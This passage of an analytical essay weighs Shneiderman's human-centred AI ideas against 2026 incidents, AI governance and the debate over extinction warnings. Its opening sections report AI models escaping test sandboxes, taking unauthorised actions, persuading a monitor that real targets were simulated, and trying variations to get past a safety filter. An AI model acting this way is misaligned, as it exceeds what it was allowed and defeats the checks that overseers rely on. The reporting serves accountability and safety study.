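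Someone worried about loss of control would reply that people will always make configuration mistakes, and that a safe system should not turn one into a break-in. Two other cases from the same summer strengthen this reply, because an accidentally open connection can't explain them. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

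The incidents also bear on whether people can understand what they supervise. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Audit trails made the investigation possible, as Shneiderman would expect, but the January incident went unnoticed until August.

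Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 casts some doubt on the assumption that designers will choose control. The company trained one version on deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned rewards only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. The company now thinks that dropping the tasks was a mistake.

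Together, the incidents are strong evidence against assuming that an AI agent's behaviour will stay within its design. They are weaker evidence that people could not stop such an agent, because nobody was trying to stop these agents. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. In limited reruns with a safety filter that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried simple variations to get past a block. Anthropic expects the filter would broadly have worked, but did not test it enough to say how often the model would have got through.

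### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has taken a position similar to Shneiderman's while pursuing a goal he distrusts. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company's AI division set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 and promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability. In September 2026 the division published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

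Shneiderman looks for control mainly in interfaces and in the organisations around a machine. Microsoft also wants to build control into the model's behaviour, which matters more when an agent works for hours without a person watching. Microsoft has not yet used its draft code of conduct in training. It plans to use a revised version from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

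The best available evidence on whether such training works comes from Anthropic, whose researchers took a partly trained Mythos 5 and gave one copy more practice at respecting limits. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

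## Extinction warnings, present harms and accountability

Outsiders who check an AI company's work have to decide which dangers to look for. Shneiderman wrote most about that choice in 2023, when two public warnings led governments to discuss whether AI could cause human extinction.

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds and loss of control. It called for new safety rules audited by outside experts, and asked governments for new regulators, a certification system and legal liability for harm.

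Shneiderman probably signed the letter. Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy on a blog, lists "Ben Shneiderman, University of Maryland". His name appears twice, but so do the names next to it, which suggests a copying mistake. The institute collected signatures through an online form and invited people to report any added in error, so the entry is not conclusive.

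If he did sign the letter, he was probably thinking of it when he wrote that spring that he sided with those who wanted to pause dissemination while development continued. The letter said it did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", but it asked companies to stop training more powerful models, which the pause he described would have allowed.

A signature would not show that Shneiderman feared extinction. The blog's list also includes Pattie Maes and Divya Siddarth, and the Future of Life Institute lists Daron Acemoglu among the prominent signatories. Siddarth and Acemoglu had co-written the paper that called AGI poorly defined.

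The second warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Maes signed this one too. Shneiderman is not among the several hundred names on the *Statement on AI Risk* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) as archived the next day, and he does not seem to have replied to it publicly.

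Signing the statement also did not necessarily mean believing that AI could cause extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed it without believing this. He took it to mean that AI was a risk worth taking seriously, as pandemics and nuclear war are.

### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Shneiderman compared two government documents published within three days of each other. President Biden's 20,000-word executive order on AI, published on 30 October, gave federal agencies more than 90 tasks, most of them due within 60 to 180 days. Agencies had to speed up visas for AI researchers and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Shneiderman liked the order's attention to workers and unions. He also praised it for turning away from "long-term worries and vague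 threats" and giving agencies practical work they could start at once.

The Bletchley Declaration came out of a summit of 28 nations, including China, held in Britain on 1 November. Shneiderman agreed with its aims but complained that it relied on words such as "must" and "should" "without indicating who does what by when". He noted that it avoided "extinction" rhetoric. He thought the companies' agreement to submit new models for testing was vague, but that Britain's planned AI Safety Institute could become a positive force. "Maybe both approaches are needed," he wrote, meaning specific tasks for agencies and wider international cooperation.

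Asking who does what by when is a good test of whether a policy will lead to action, but not of which dangers it should address, because a government can set a deadline for work on loss of control as easily as for work on bias. The executive order included some work on both. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and its definition of such models covered those that could help novices make biological weapons or could evade human control through deception. Shneiderman was right that the order was more specific than the declaration, but the order still addressed long-term worries.

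President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of its deadlines had passed by then, but the reporting requirement ended with it. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lasted longer and ran one of the 2026 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The vaguer approach therefore produced a working outside tester, which supports Shneiderman's suggestion that both approaches were needed.

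### How the proposed remedies assign responsibility

Shneiderman's note also listed the work he wanted done, including audit trails, open reporting of incidents and independent oversight. His 2022 web page on human-centered AI adds safety culture, which he assigns to managers. He makes software teams responsible for building reliable systems and outside bodies responsible for certifying the results.

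If a hospital program recommended ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse gave it, an audit trail would contain the patient's details, the recommendation and what the nurse did next. Investigators could then tell whether the program miscalculated, someone mistyped the patient's weight, or the nurse dismissed a warning. The software team has to build the audit trail in advance, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the record afterwards.

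An incident report makes the hospital responsible for telling others what happened, so the manufacturer can correct the program and other hospitals can check their own patients. Reports of near misses, such as a nurse noticing the wrong dose in time, reveal the same fault before it hurts anyone.

Managers are responsible for safety culture. Nurses will stop reporting errors if those who do lose their jobs, and engineers will learn not to delay a release over a doubtful test if the manufacturer's managers reward only fast releases. Investigators can therefore hold managers responsible for an accident even if none of them worked on the program.

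Independent oversight means that someone who does not answer to the manufacturer judges whether the program is safe. Under Shneiderman's proposal, accounting firms would carry out audits, insurance companies would compensate people for failures, civil society organisations would promote design principles, and professional bodies would write voluntary standards. He also accepts government regulation and thinks it can increase innovation if done properly.

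These remedies suit failures that are fairly common and limited in size. An insurer can price coverage for dosing errors because it has records of earlier ones, and higher premiums give careless manufacturers a reason to improve. It has no records for a disaster that has never happened, and it could not pay the claims from one large enough to bankrupt it. Audits and incident reports are more useful against catastrophe, if they reveal warning signs early enough.

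Shneiderman's remedies covered large harms as well as small ones. According to his HCI International history, he sorted AI systems in one of his notes to the Google Group by how much harm they could do and how fast they operated, to help decide how much oversight each needed. A system that could do enormous harm within minutes would presumably need the most.

### The distraction argument

Other critics of the 2023 warnings went further than Shneiderman. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the May statement "self-serving hype" and said it distracted the public and regulators from current harms such as biased algorithms, exploited labour and stolen data. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks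 come from the people who control the technology. Seth Lazar's name is on the blog's list of signatories to the March letter, so he too may have supported a pause while doubting that extinction was the priority.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such complaints into an explicit argument. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
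   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
   - it helps companies steer discussion towards future risks;
   - it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from those harms.

This conclusion is about cause and effect. Anyone who wants people to talk less about extinction also has to argue that present harms deserve the attention more.

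Shneiderman's views are closest to that further claim. He welcomed a shift to short-term problems, and in 2024 he said he would rather spend his time designing AI with positive outcomes. In 2019 he wrote that dreams of humanlike machines were distracting researchers from more useful work, but he was criticising enthusiasts, not people who warned of extinction. In his known writing he does not claim that extinction warnings caused governments to neglect present harms, or that companies issue them to avoid regulation.

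Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained this better than talk of existential risk did. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks. AI companies also respond to present problems that damage their brands, as Google did when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images of people. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

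They also rejected the assumption that attention to one kind of risk must take attention away from another, though they accepted that some choices involve a trade-off. For instance, removing bias from training data may help people now but do little to prevent a catastrophe. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter and so has a stake in whether the argument holds.

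Their evidence about politicians is now out of date. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Politicians have begun to legislate for severe future risks, which supports the first premise. The second premise still looks doubtful, because two weeks after signing the catastrophic-risk law, Newsom signed another on the harm companion chatbots can do to children and other users.

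The same paper assesses an argument from human frailty that is closer to Shneiderman's outlook. The argument is that AI could cause extinction only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, and that society has little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers because there are already good reasons to reduce those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Shneiderman's insistence that people are always responsible has a similar limit, because even when it is clear who should act, they still need to know what could go wrong.

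The remaining argument is that people will have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence could destroy them, starting with the decision not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues think intervention is more promising before it exists than afterwards, when it could anticipate attempts to switch it off. But laboratories would need to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and none of them joined the pause requested in the March letter.

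### Survey experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

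Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

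The table gives the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
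| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such fall. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

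This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which warnings about extinction make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants answered just after reading a few headlines, so the experiments could not show the effects of years of such coverage. They also did not measure how legislators spend their time or where research money goes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

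Extinction warnings may also engage the public less than both sides assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If so, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

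### Incident reports and audits in the new laws

American states have begun to use two of Shneiderman's remedies, incident reports and outside audits, against severe risks that he seldom discusses. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

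An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises since Trump revoked Biden's order. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Though voluntary, these commitments state who will do what by when, as Shneiderman wanted in 2023.

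The methods Shneiderman recommends for everyday failures can therefore also serve people who fear catastrophe, and the two agendas compete less than the 2023 debate suggested. They still differ over which events companies should report. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or injury and, in some cases, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Anthropic would probably not have to report the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests under these rules, because nobody was hurt and it found no concealment. Shneiderman's approach would treat them as near misses, which he wants companies to report.

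The laws also do little about many present harms. An employer that uses a small, biased program to reject job applicants is not a frontier developer, so these laws do not require it to report anything. Legislators have to deal with such cases separately, and they have limited time to do so.

The auditors' independence is also a problem. Under the White House commitments, each company hires its own auditor and could look for a more lenient one next time. Shneiderman's proposal to use accounting firms has the same weakness, since companies usually pay the firms that audit their accounts. An auditor that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to report that the developer's next model is unsafe to train, which is the finding that people worried about loss of control most need.
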